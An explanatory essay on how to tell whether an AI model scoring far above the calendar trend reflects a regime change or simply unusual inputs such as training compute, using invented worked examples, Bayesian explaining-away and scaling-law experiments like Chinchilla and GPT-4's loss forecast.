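# Explaining a jump in AI capability by its inputs before calling it a regime change

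## What counts as an input, a trend and a regime change

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) often plot new models' test scores against their release dates and fit a line through the points. This line, the calendar trend, gives a rough forecast of the next model's score. Sometimes a model scores far above it. One explanation is that the way AI progresses has changed, which writers on the subject call a regime change. A more ordinary explanation is that the developer put unusually large resources into that model, and any model built on the same budget would have scored as high. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts for later models.

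To see the difference, suppose a laboratory releases a model every six months. It trains the first four with the same methods and each time doubles the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. It then trains the fifth with sixteen times the compute of the fourth. Here are the scores by date, next to a calendar trend fitted to the first four models.

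| Model | Released | Score | Calendar trend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January, year 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B | July, year 1 | 103 | 103 | 0 |
| C | January, year 2 | 106 | 106 | 0 |
| D | July, year 2 | 109 | 109 | 0 |
| E | January, year 3 | 121 | 112 | +9 |

Here are the same scores by compute, with model A's compute set to 1. An input trend is a line fitted to scores against what went into the models. In this example, it rises 3 points with every doubling of compute.

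| Model | Training compute | Doublings since A | Score | Input trend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 103 | 103 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 106 | 106 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 3 | 109 | 109 | 0 |
| E | 128 | 7 | 121 | 121 | 0 |

Model E is nine points above the calendar trend and exactly on the input trend. The calendar trend was straight only because the laboratory had been doubling its compute on schedule, and it ended when the laboratory departed from that schedule. The relation between compute and score stayed the same throughout. Real cases are messier because methods change from one model to the next and outsiders often don't know how much compute was used. Even in this example, placing model E on the input trend means extrapolating a line fitted between 1 and 8 units to 128.

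### What goes into a model

Training compute is only one of the inputs. A model also uses compute when it answers, and reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they reply, can use a lot of it. The same model can therefore get different scores depending on how much compute it uses to answer. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that results often depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and the compute it may use for an answer. Comparing a new model at its highest-compute setting with old ones at their defaults could produce a jump that comes only from the extra compute used to answer.

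Data is harder to count. More data of the same kind mostly shows up as more training compute, because the model has to process it, but better data does not. Developers now pay experts to write and check training material, and they commission reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks that a model practises on and is rewarded for completing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks inputs to AI, puts OpenAI and Anthropic's data-related spending, including environments, in the billions of dollars in its essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

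Some data also takes compute to produce. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. The essay's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. The usual accounts count only the small model's compute, so a distilled model can appear well above the input trend because the compute used earlier to train its teacher is left out.

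Algorithms, meaning the design of the model and the procedure for training it, have no natural unit, so researchers measure them by the compute they save. If a new method reaches an old score with a fifth of the compute, its efficiency gain is 5. Epoch AI defines effective compute as that gain multiplied by training compute, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate, drawn from hundreds of historical language models, that over ten years methods became roughly 22,000 times more efficient while compute grew by seven orders of magnitude. Together, these gains increased effective compute by a factor of about 2 × 10¹¹.

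"Algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name for this quantity. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts algorithms, data quality and training techniques together, because each lets a model reach the same capability with less compute and the public record rarely separates them. Most estimates measure a residual, the part of a gain that remains after accounting for compute.

Ho and colleagues put the whole relation in one line:

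C = k · log F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability a given multiplication of compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. Raising b by Δb has the same effect as multiplying compute by the efficiency gain, exp(Δb/k). The slope of the calendar trend is k times the growth rate of compute, plus the rate at which b rises. Capability can follow a straight line over time without an underlying law of nature, as long as this sum stays roughly constant.

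### How the scores come about

Any single benchmark is a poor yardstick for long trends, since weak models all score near zero on hard tests and strong ones all score near 100% on easy tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

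C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, meaning how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can still have very different slopes. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML (α = 0.08) but only about 13 on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21). A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark results alone. Because it doesn't use release dates or compute, plotting the capability scores against either isn't circular.

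The scale of the index is arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The *Rosetta Stone* paper uses a different convention, under which GPT-5 scores 2.65. Only comparisons between models are meaningful. Epoch intends a ten-point step to mean the same anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the assumed S-curve. Another curve of similar shape would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the exact size of a gap or a small bend in the trend line.

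Old scores also change, because all scores are estimated jointly and each new model or benchmark result slightly shifts the others. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 142.28 and 146.76 in one edition of Epoch AI's table, and 142.67 and 147.06 in a later one. These shifts are small compared with the uncertainty (o1's 90% interval in the later edition is 140.92 to 143.72), but someone measuring a jump of a few points should take every score from the same edition.

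Anthropic adapted the method and calls its version the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few results link the internal data to the public data, so AECI and ECI values are not directly comparable. For its trend line, Anthropic uses each model's score at its best setting and drops any model that does not score higher than all earlier ones.

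METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, introduced a different kind of measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, run the AI model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled newcomer two hours, however long the model itself takes. Horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so people usually plot them on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points on it corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The time horizon measure has also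 changed. METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

### Four things people call a regime change

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, asks whether that model's high score is a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. There are more than two possibilities, and the example of the invented laboratory helps distinguish them. After model E, the laboratory releases F, G and H, again six months apart.

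| What the scores do after model E (121) | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old line | 115 | 118 | 121 |
| Follow a parallel line above it | 124 | 127 | 130 |
| Follow a steeper line | 127 | 133 | 139 |
| Follow a line that keeps steepening | 125 | 132 | 143 |

After a one-off burst, later models should return to the old line. The laboratory spent heavily once and then went back to its schedule, on which F gets 32 units of compute, G 64 and H 128. Model H arrives eighteen months after E with the same compute and the same score. People do call the jump at E a regime change when they see it, but they are wrong, because neither the growth of inputs nor their yield has changed permanently. Something close to this pattern has occurred. According to figures from Anthropic that a reader quotes under *Over eight months of progress in two*, Mythos Preview sat about 5.8 AECI points above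 the earlier line, and the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, only about 1.0 above it. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, though, so a trend line that includes only record-setting models leaves it out. Such a line cannot show a return to the old trend until a later model sets a new record.

Faster growth of inputs is a regime change in the first proper sense. If the laboratory starts to quadruple its compute every six months instead of doubling it, each model scores 6 points higher than the last and the calendar trend becomes steeper, but the input trend does not change. How long such growth can last depends more on money, chips and electricity than on algorithms.

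The second sense of "regime change" is a new relation between inputs and capability, which can take two forms. First, the quality of methods, b, may jump once. Suppose model E had used only its scheduled 16 units and gained its nine extra points from a method that cut the compute needed by a factor of eight. Later models would keep that advantage and still add 3 points each, so they would follow a line parallel to the old one. Second, k itself may rise, so that each doubling of compute adds 6 points. The line would then be steeper even if compute kept growing at the old rate.

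A permanently bigger budget could also produce the parallel line. A laboratory that moved to a bigger budget and kept doubling from 128 units would get exactly the same scores: 124, 127 and 130. This is a lasting level shift, but not a regime change by the definition used here, because inputs still grow at their old rate and yield the same gains. Distinguishing a permanently bigger budget from a permanently better method requires plotting scores against compute, because the two look the same when plotted against dates.

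The third sense is a feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Whether progress accelerates depends on what Epoch AI calls the returns to software research. If doubling all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, the returns are r. Suppose AI does all the research and its output grows in proportion to its efficiency. If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. If r is exactly 1, the logarithm of efficiency rises in a straight line. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and the loop dies out. So only a loop with r above 1 should produce a line that keeps steepening, and a weaker loop could be mistaken for an ordinary slope change or go unnoticed. Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1.

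Model F's score is enough to identify a one-off burst, which would put F at 115, while the other three rows put it between 124 and 127. That three-point spread is about as wide as the interval around o1's score in Epoch's table, so F's score can't reliably separate those three rows. An observer also needs G's score to tell a parallel line from a steeper one. Telling a steeper line from one that keeps steepening requires at least H's score, and probably later ones, because the two differ by only one point at G.

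### When an algorithm is an input

A new algorithm can count as either a regime change or an input, depending on whether scores are plotted against training compute or effective compute. Against training compute, a model with a much better method scores above the trend, which looks like a new relation between inputs and capability. Effective compute includes the gain from the better method, so on that plot the model sits further to the right, on the trend line. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, some months after scores had begun to climb faster. Ho and colleagues describe the rise of these models in both ways, as "a notable algorithmic improvement and paradigm shift."

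Neither plot is wrong, but the second can be misused. If someone calculates the efficiency gain from the score it is supposed to explain, every model will fall on the line by construction, and a jump of any size will look normal. The gain can explain the jump only if it is estimated from separate evidence, such as experiments that train small models with and without the new method.

A method's efficiency gain also depends on scale if it changes k as well as b. Suppose a new method adds 6 points per doubling of compute instead of 3, starting from model A's score. With 8 units of compute it reaches 118, for which the old method would need 64 units, an efficiency gain of 8. With 128 units it reaches 142, for which the old method would need 16,384, a gain of 128. Effective compute is then a single number only at a stated scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts algorithmic advances into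 those that help mainly at high compute and those that help at any scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that progress might work this way, with compute requirements falling faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they assume a constant k because they lack the data to test whether it varies.

A jump "explained by algorithms" can still be a regime change. A method that saves the same factor of compute at every scale shifts the trend line once and can reasonably count as an input. But if a method increases the gain from each further doubling of compute, it changes the slope for every later model trained with it, which is a regime change even when we can name the method.

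## How a known cause changes the probability of a regime change

When a laboratory finds a cause for a jump, a regime change usually becomes less probable, but it is still possible because something else may have changed too. The probability can fall a lot or very little, and in some situations it rises. To work out which applies, the laboratory has to estimate how likely the jump was under each explanation.

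### Explaining away

When two causes could each have produced an event, finding one of them usually makes the other less probable. This is called explaining away. *Unifying Computing and Cognition* quotes a 1988 book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which says that if A implies B, C implies B and B is true, then learning that C is true makes A less credible. His example is a burglar alarm. When someone phones to say that the alarm has gone off, a burglary becomes probable. If the radio then reports an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm, a burglary becomes less probable, even though earthquakes don't prevent burglaries.

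The two causes can be unrelated until the event happens. They then become linked because either could explain the event, so ruling out one makes the other more likely. *Probabilistic Inferences in Bayesian Networks* (2010) gives the example of a pavement that rain or a sprinkler could have made wet. Learning that it rained makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on, and learning that it didn't rain makes it more likely.

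Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, asked people to think aloud about a longer chain. Harry is visiting a new acquaintance and starts to sneeze, either because he is getting a cold or because he is allergic to a cat. In the numerical version, his sneezing raises the probability of a cold from 8% to 52%. He then notices small paw prints on the furniture, which suggest a cat and lower the probability of a cold to about 27%. When he hears a small dog barking next door, the probability rises to 44%, because the dog could have left the prints. Most people correctly judged whether each observation made a cold more or less likely, without using numbers.

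The dog has nothing to do with colds and matters only because it weakens the evidence for the rival explanation. Evidence about AI inputs can work the same way. Suppose a developer rents an enormous data centre shortly before releasing a surprisingly good model. That makes a large training run more likely and a regime change less likely. If the developer turns out to have used the data centre to serve customers, a regime change becomes more likely again.

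Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, connect the pattern to Occam's razor, since confirming one cause reduces the need to invoke others. They also point out that confirming one cause sometimes makes another more credible.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, J is the jump, C is the discovery that the developer trained the model in a very large run, and R is a regime change, meaning a lasting change in what inputs yield. Before the model came out, R had a probability of 10% and C had a probability of 20%, and neither made the other more likely. The table multiplies the probability of each combination of R and C by the chance that it produces a jump.

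| Combination | Probability beforehand | Chance of a jump | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72% | 2% | 1.44% |
| Large run only | 18% | 50% | 9.00% |
| Regime change only | 8% | 50% | 4.00% |
| Both | 2% | 80% | 1.60% |
| Total | 100% | | 16.04% |

The overall chance of a jump is 16.04%, and the combinations that include a regime change contribute 5.60 percentage points of that. Once the jump has happened, the probability of a regime change is therefore 5.60 / 16.04, or about 35%.

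If the developer then confirms a very large run, only the combinations with a large run remain. They total 10.60 points, of which 1.60 involve a regime change, so the probability of a regime change falls to 15%. If the developer instead shows convincingly that there was no such run, the probability rises to 4.00 / 5.44, or 74%.

The 15% is still above the original 10% because the jump remains weak evidence for R. Even with a large run, a jump is 1.6 times as likely with a regime change (80%) as without one (50%). If the run would have produced the jump just as often either way, the probability of R would return to 10%. In this example, a complete explanation cancels the evidence from the jump but doesn't count against a regime change. Someone who thought a regime change fairly likely before the model came out should still think so.

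The result depends heavily on how often a large run would be enough on its own to produce the jump. The next table varies that number and holds the others fixed.

| Chance that a large run alone gives a jump | R after the jump | R if there was a large run | R if there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 47% | 74% |
| 20% | 53% | 31% | 74% |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 74% |
| 80% | 26% | 10% | 74% |

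Two people can therefore agree that a developer used a great deal of compute and still put the probability of a regime change at 47% and 10%. They disagree about how much additional compute improves capability, which researchers can estimate by experiment.

### The search has to be able to go either way

An observer who has seen the jump but knows nothing about the training run should give a large run a probability of 10.60 / 16.04, or 66%. The two possible answers then average back to the current belief:

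0.66 × 15% + 0.34 × 74% = 35%

Whatever the numbers are, if finding a large run would lower R, then finding that there was none must raise it. This is because the probabilities someone might hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to the probability they hold now. For the same reason, the less expected answer must change R more. Here, finding a large run lowers R by 20 points, while finding that there was none, the less expected answer, raises it by 39.

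If finding a large training run lowers the probability of a regime change, finding none should raise it. Some people looking into a jump treat a large run as proof that nothing unusual happened, but treat the absence of one as a sign that the developer is hiding something, so their probability can only go down. If they are that sure of a hidden run, their probability of a regime change should already be low, and confirming the run should barely change it.

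Failing to find a large run is weaker evidence than learning that there was none. Suppose an outsider's search would find a large run 60% of the time if there was one. A search that finds nothing then raises R from 35% to 48%, whereas learning that there was no large run would raise it to 74%. Outside estimates of compute are often rough, so this situation is common.

The jump itself may also be in doubt, for instance because the score has a wide interval or comes from a few benchmarks. The score then raises the probability of a regime change less, so finding a known cause lowers it less. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 2013) measures such indirect evidence by how many times likelier it is if the event happened than if it didn't. If the ratio is 1, the evidence has no bearing on whether the event happened, and the two causes remain independent.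 Suppose the ratio is 4 in the worked example, so a score like this one is four times as likely after a real jump. The score then raises the probability of R only to 18%, and finding a large run lowers it to 13%.

### When a regime change makes large runs more likely

So far we have assumed that a regime change doesn't affect the size of training runs. That assumption fails most obviously for the other kind of regime change, a lasting rise in the growth of inputs, because very large runs are one form of that rise. Let R now mean this kind of change, and suppose that a very large run is 90% likely with it and 20% likely without it. The other numbers stay the same.

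The jump now raises the probability of a regime change (R) to 42%. Learning that there was a large run raises it to 44%, while learning that there was none lowers it to 26%. The large run helps explain the jump, which makes R less likely, but such a run is also more likely under R, and the two effects nearly cancel. Most of the evidence for R comes from the run, which would have raised the probability from 10% to 33% without any jump.

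A general rule covers both versions of the example. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, and learning C changes the odds on R as follows:

new odds on R = old odds on R × P(C given J and R) / P(C given J and not R)

So finding the run (C) after a jump (J) raises the probability of a regime change (R) only if P(C given J and R) is greater than P(C given J and not R). When the causes were independent, these probabilities were 29% and 86%, so finding the run cut the odds of a regime change to a third of their previous value. With the dependence, the probabilities are 94% and 86%, so finding the run raises the odds slightly.

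Both probabilities take the jump as given, which people easily forget. As a result, a large run can be evidence against a regime change even if regime changes make large runs more common. Suppose a large run is 50% likely with a regime change, instead of 90%, and still 20% likely without one. After a jump, these figures become 62% and 86%, because a jump without a regime change almost requires a large run. Finding the run therefore lowers the probability of a regime change from 38% to 31%. In this example, a regime change has to make large runs about 80% likely before finding one stops lowering its probability.

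### Causes that need each other

A large run can also raise the probability of a regime change when the two are independent. Henrion and Druzdzel proved an exact condition for independent causes, which compares two products. The first is the chance of the event with both causes times its chance with neither, and the second is its chance with one cause alone times its chance with the other alone. If the first product is smaller, then once the event has occurred, finding one cause lowers the probability of the other. In the worked example, the first product is 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016 and the second is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, so finding a large run lowers the probability of a regime change by a wide margin. Wellman and Henrion call the property measured by this comparison product synergy.

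Explaining away always occurs in a noisy-OR model, where each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the event. It may not occur when the causes work mainly in combination. Henrion and Druzdzel give the example of smoke, which could come from flammable material and a source of ignition together. Someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material has more reason to suspect a source of ignition.

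Finding a known cause can make a regime change more likely, as when a new training method pays off only at very large scale. Let R again mean a lasting change in what inputs yield. Suppose a jump has a 2% chance with neither R nor a large training run, 5% with either one alone and 80% with both. Seeing the jump raises the probability of R from 10% to 46%, and finding that there was a large run raises it to 64%. The run was probably needed for the jump but would rarely have produced it alone.

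Druzdzel and Henrion constructed an example in which explaining away holds when an observer knows whether a third cause is present, but reverses when the observer doesn't know. In the table below, the third cause is an undisclosed algorithm that is present half the time. The chances of a jump come from their example, and the starting probabilities for R and C are again 10% and 20%.

| What the observer knows about the algorithm | R after the jump | R after also finding a large run |
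|---|---|---|
| It was present | 13% | 12% |
| It was absent | 50% | 35% |
| Nothing | 16% | 18% |

The last row is surprising but correct. Finding the large run lowers the probability of the hidden algorithm from 90% to 75%, and R is much more probable when there was no algorithm. This indirectly raises the probability of R by more than the run directly lowers it. Druzdzel and Henrion show that this reversal cannot happen in a noisy-OR, so it also depends on causes that strengthen each other. An outsider who knows a developer's compute but not its methods can't entirely rule out this situation.

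### Causes that explain part of a jump

The size of a jump is often the most useful thing about it, and it is lost if we record only that a jump happened. Suppose a model scores 8 points above the calendar trend, and models normally scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. The model is then four standard deviations, or 4 sigma, above the trend. If the scatter follows a bell curve, chance alone would put about one model in 30,000 that far above it.

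Now suppose the model had extra compute, and earlier evidence says that this much extra compute should add 6 points, give or take 3. That leaves a residual of 2 points. The right yardstick for it combines the ordinary scatter with the uncertainty in the prediction:

√(2² + 3²) = 3.6 points

Two points is about 0.6 of that, and more than half of all models would fall at least two points above or below their prediction. A jump can therefore be unremarkable even if compute doesn't explain all of it.

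An unremarkable residual does not rule out a regime change too small to notice, though. The next table starts R at 10% and shows how a residual of 2 points changes it, depending on how many points a regime change would have added beyond the effect of the compute. The ratio is the likelihood of that residual with the regime change divided by its likelihood without it.

| Points the regime change would add | Ratio | R afterwards |
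|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.17 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.29 | 3% |

A regime change worth 8 points would have put the model about 14 points above the trend, so a score only 8 points above is real evidence against a change of that size. R can therefore fall below its starting value here, unlike in the worked example, where a jump of any size counted the same. But for someone who expected a regime change to be worth 2 to 5 points, the score is almost no evidence either way.

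A vague enough prediction also makes the test easy to pass. If the uncertainty about compute's effect were 10 points instead of 3, an 8-point jump would be within one standard deviation even if the predicted effect were zero. The analyst therefore has to estimate the uncertainty from evidence gathered before the jump, because widening it afterwards can make any score look normal.

Training more models reduces only part of the uncertainty. If a developer trains four models with the same large amount of compute, the scatter in their average is 1 point, down from 2 for a single model. An error in the estimate of that compute's effect would apply equally to all four, so the combined uncertainty falls only from 3.6 points to 3.2.

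### Causes found afterwards

People usually look for the cause of a jump only after they have seen it. There are many candidates, including training compute, inference compute, expert-written data, reinforcement-learning environments, distillation from a larger model and several kinds of algorithm, so a determined search will nearly always find something unusual about a new model.

Suppose a search after a jump finds a plausible cause 95% of the time if there was no regime change, and 85% of the time if there was. Finding one multiplies the odds of a regime change by 0.85 / 0.95, which lowers the probability from 34.9% to 32.4%. Only an unsuccessful search would change the probability much, raising it to 62%.

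In the worked example, the large run was 86% likely to turn up without a regime change but only 29% likely with one, so finding it was strong evidence against a regime change. Finding some cause or other is much weaker evidence, because it is almost as likely with a regime change as without one.

If an investigator checks ten features of a new model, and each would look unusual in a quarter of all models regardless of score, at least one will look unusual in 94% of models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a similar problem in a study that compared many early childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. The study found several high correlations, but with so many pairs to compare, some were likely to appear by chance.

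Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it (accommodation). John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and argued that theories that predict their evidence merely tend to have other reasons behind them. Hitchcock and Sober (2004) take a middle position in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggesting that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, or fitting a theory so closely to the data that it also fits the noise.

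In their example, a scientist named Penny builds a theory from part of the data and uses it to predict the rest accurately, while another scientist, Annie, sees all the data before she proposes a theory. If they propose the same theory, Penny's has no advantage. But when other people can't see the theories or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and they have no such evidence about Annie.

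To explain a jump, Penny would fit a trend to older models' inputs and scores, then predict the new model's score from its compute before seeing the result. Annie would wait for the score and then find contributions from compute, data and algorithms that add up to it. If Annie published every figure she used and supported each with separate experiments, her account could be as good as Penny's. But outsiders usually see a finished list of causes and don't know how many other lists would have explained the score equally well.

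Hitchcock and Sober build on the Akaike Information Criterion, a formula for scoring models. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, a model's score is the logarithm of the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of that model, minus the number of adjustable parameters. A more complicated model scores higher only if its better fit outweighs the penalty for its extra parameters.

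Suppose an analyst adds a parameter that moves only the surprising model off the trend. If errors follow a bell curve, the parameter improves the fit by half the square of the model's deviation in standard deviations. For the unexplained 8-point jump, the improvement is 8 and the penalty for the extra parameter is 1, so the criterion favours adding it. For the 2 points left after counting compute, the improvement is only about 0.15, so the criterion favours leaving the parameter out, and there is little reason to look for another cause. The criterion can't identify what caused the 8-point jump, because any cause that moved this one model by the same amount would fit equally well.

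Using a score to build an explanation isn't always circular. The philosopher John Worrall gives an example from the wave theory of light, in which physicists can calculate the wavelength of light from the pattern in a two-slit experiment. The pattern supports that wavelength only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave, but physicists can then use the wavelength to predict the result of a one-slit experiment. Similarly, an efficiency gain that an analyst calculates from a jump can't explain that jump, but the analyst can use it to predict how well the algorithm should work in the developer's next model, and that prediction could fail.

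The most useful precaution is to decide what would count as a cause before looking for one. The claim should be specific enough that it could turn out to be false, such as "if the developer used more than eight times the usual compute, that explains most of the jump", because a vague claim like "something about this model was unusual" will almost never turn out to be false.

### Causes of a change in slope

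Sometimes the claim is that the calendar trend has become permanently steeper, rather than that a single model scored too high. People often respond by pointing to the enormous growth of compute, but this explains a steeper trend only if compute started to grow faster.

Here is an invented trend that steepens from 8 points a year to 13, split into what compute and better methods contribute.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
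|---|---|---|
| Doublings of compute a year | 2 | 2 |
| Points for each doubling | 3 | 3 |
| Points a year from compute | 6 | 6 |
| Points a year from better methods | 2 | 7 |
| Slope of the calendar trend | 8 | 13 |

Compute accounts for three quarters of the progress in the earlier period and nearly half in the later one, but none of the increase in the rate of progress. An input whose growth rate and yield both stayed the same cannot by itself explain a change of slope. The probability rule leads to the same conclusion, since compute is equally likely to keep doubling at its old rate with or without a regime change. Finding that it did so should therefore not change R.

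To produce the whole increase, compute would have had to double about 3.7 times a year, growing roughly thirteenfold a year instead of fourfold. An observer can check the record for such a speed-up. If it lasted, it would itself be a regime change in the growth of inputs. Alternatively, each doubling might have started to yield 5.5 points instead of 3. Compute would then explain the steeper line without growing any faster, but only because of a regime change in what inputs yield.

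The relevant growth rate for an input is proportional. If a developer adds the same number of chips every year, its chip count grows by a smaller percentage each year, however large the total gets.

Total compute can also grow at its usual rate while one part of it grows much faster. Suppose a developer's total training compute quadruples in a year, as usual, while the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 40%. Compute for reinforcement learning would then grow 32-fold. If it has a larger effect on scores than other training compute, it could steepen the trend for as long as its share keeps rising, but that share can't exceed 100%.

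One unusual model at the end of a short series can change the slope of a fitted line even when the underlying trend hasn't changed, and a one-off input can then explain the whole apparent change. For the invented laboratory, a straight line fitted to models A to E rises by 4.8 points every six months instead of 3, only because of the large run behind model E.

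## Training experiments on how much capability each input buys

How much a large training run lowers the probability of a regime change depends mainly on how often a run of that size would have produced the jump by itself. Researchers can estimate this by training several models that differ in only one input. They can't estimate it from a trend over time, because compute and data have grown for years while methods improved, and many different ways of dividing the gains among the three would fit the same trend.

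### What ten times the compute does to loss

The best-known experiments of this kind measure loss instead of benchmark scores. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, so lower is better.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They fitted this formula, usually named after Chinchilla, the model they built to test their results:

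L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit gives the constants E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale, because α and β are nearly equal. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore multiply both parameters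 and tokens by about √10, or 3.16.

| | Chinchilla's size | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Model-size term | 0.0815 | 0.0546 |
| Data term | 0.0752 | 0.0493 |
| Loss | 1.9739 | 1.9211 |

A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053, or less than 3%. The part of the loss that training can remove falls by a third. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and no amount of compute could raise it above 16.2%. Another tenfold increase would lower the loss by only 0.035.

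The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published give a first gain of 0.072 instead of 0.053. Two fits to largely the same experiments therefore differ by more than a third in their estimates of the gain from ten times the compute, even though this is the most studied relation in the field.

A model's compute isn't enough to predict its loss, either. Chinchilla used about the same compute as the earlier Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which was over seven points higher than Gopher and couldn't be explained by counting FLOP alone. With the corrected constants, Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give a loss of 2.00, which a better-balanced model could reach with about half the compute.

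### Forecasting a model before it exists

A developer can fit a formula like this to small models and use it to predict the loss of a large one. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, released in 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is compute, to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with "at most 10,000x less compute". It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's main training run had started, without using any of the run's partial results, and the forecast was very accurate when tested on internal code that was not in the training data.

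The GPT-4 Technical Report also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, by extrapolating from models trained with at most 1,000 times less compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss is close to what an observer of a jump would want. GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 scored in the top tenth, yet GPT-4's loss fell on a line that OpenAI had drawn beforehand. Outsiders couldn't have drawn that line because OpenAI kept the model's size and training compute secret.

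Marin's *About Delphi* describes a similar forecast for an open series of models. The team registered a prediction for its largest run, of 10²³ FLOP, using 300 times less compute than that run, and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Because loss changes slowly with compute, a 0.2% difference in loss at that scale corresponds to a difference of about 10% in compute on the corrected Chinchilla formula. The forecast was still precise enough to reveal a modest departure from the trend.

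Other forecasts have been less accurate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed a slight curve in their data, which made projections from very small models differ from those based on larger ones. When a new model's loss misses a forecast based on much smaller runs, the cause may be a slight error that was already in the formula.

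### Why scores can jump when loss doesn't

Few people care about loss for its own sake, and benchmark scores often change much more abruptly than loss does. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then improved sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP. LaMDA models did the same at 10²³ FLOP.

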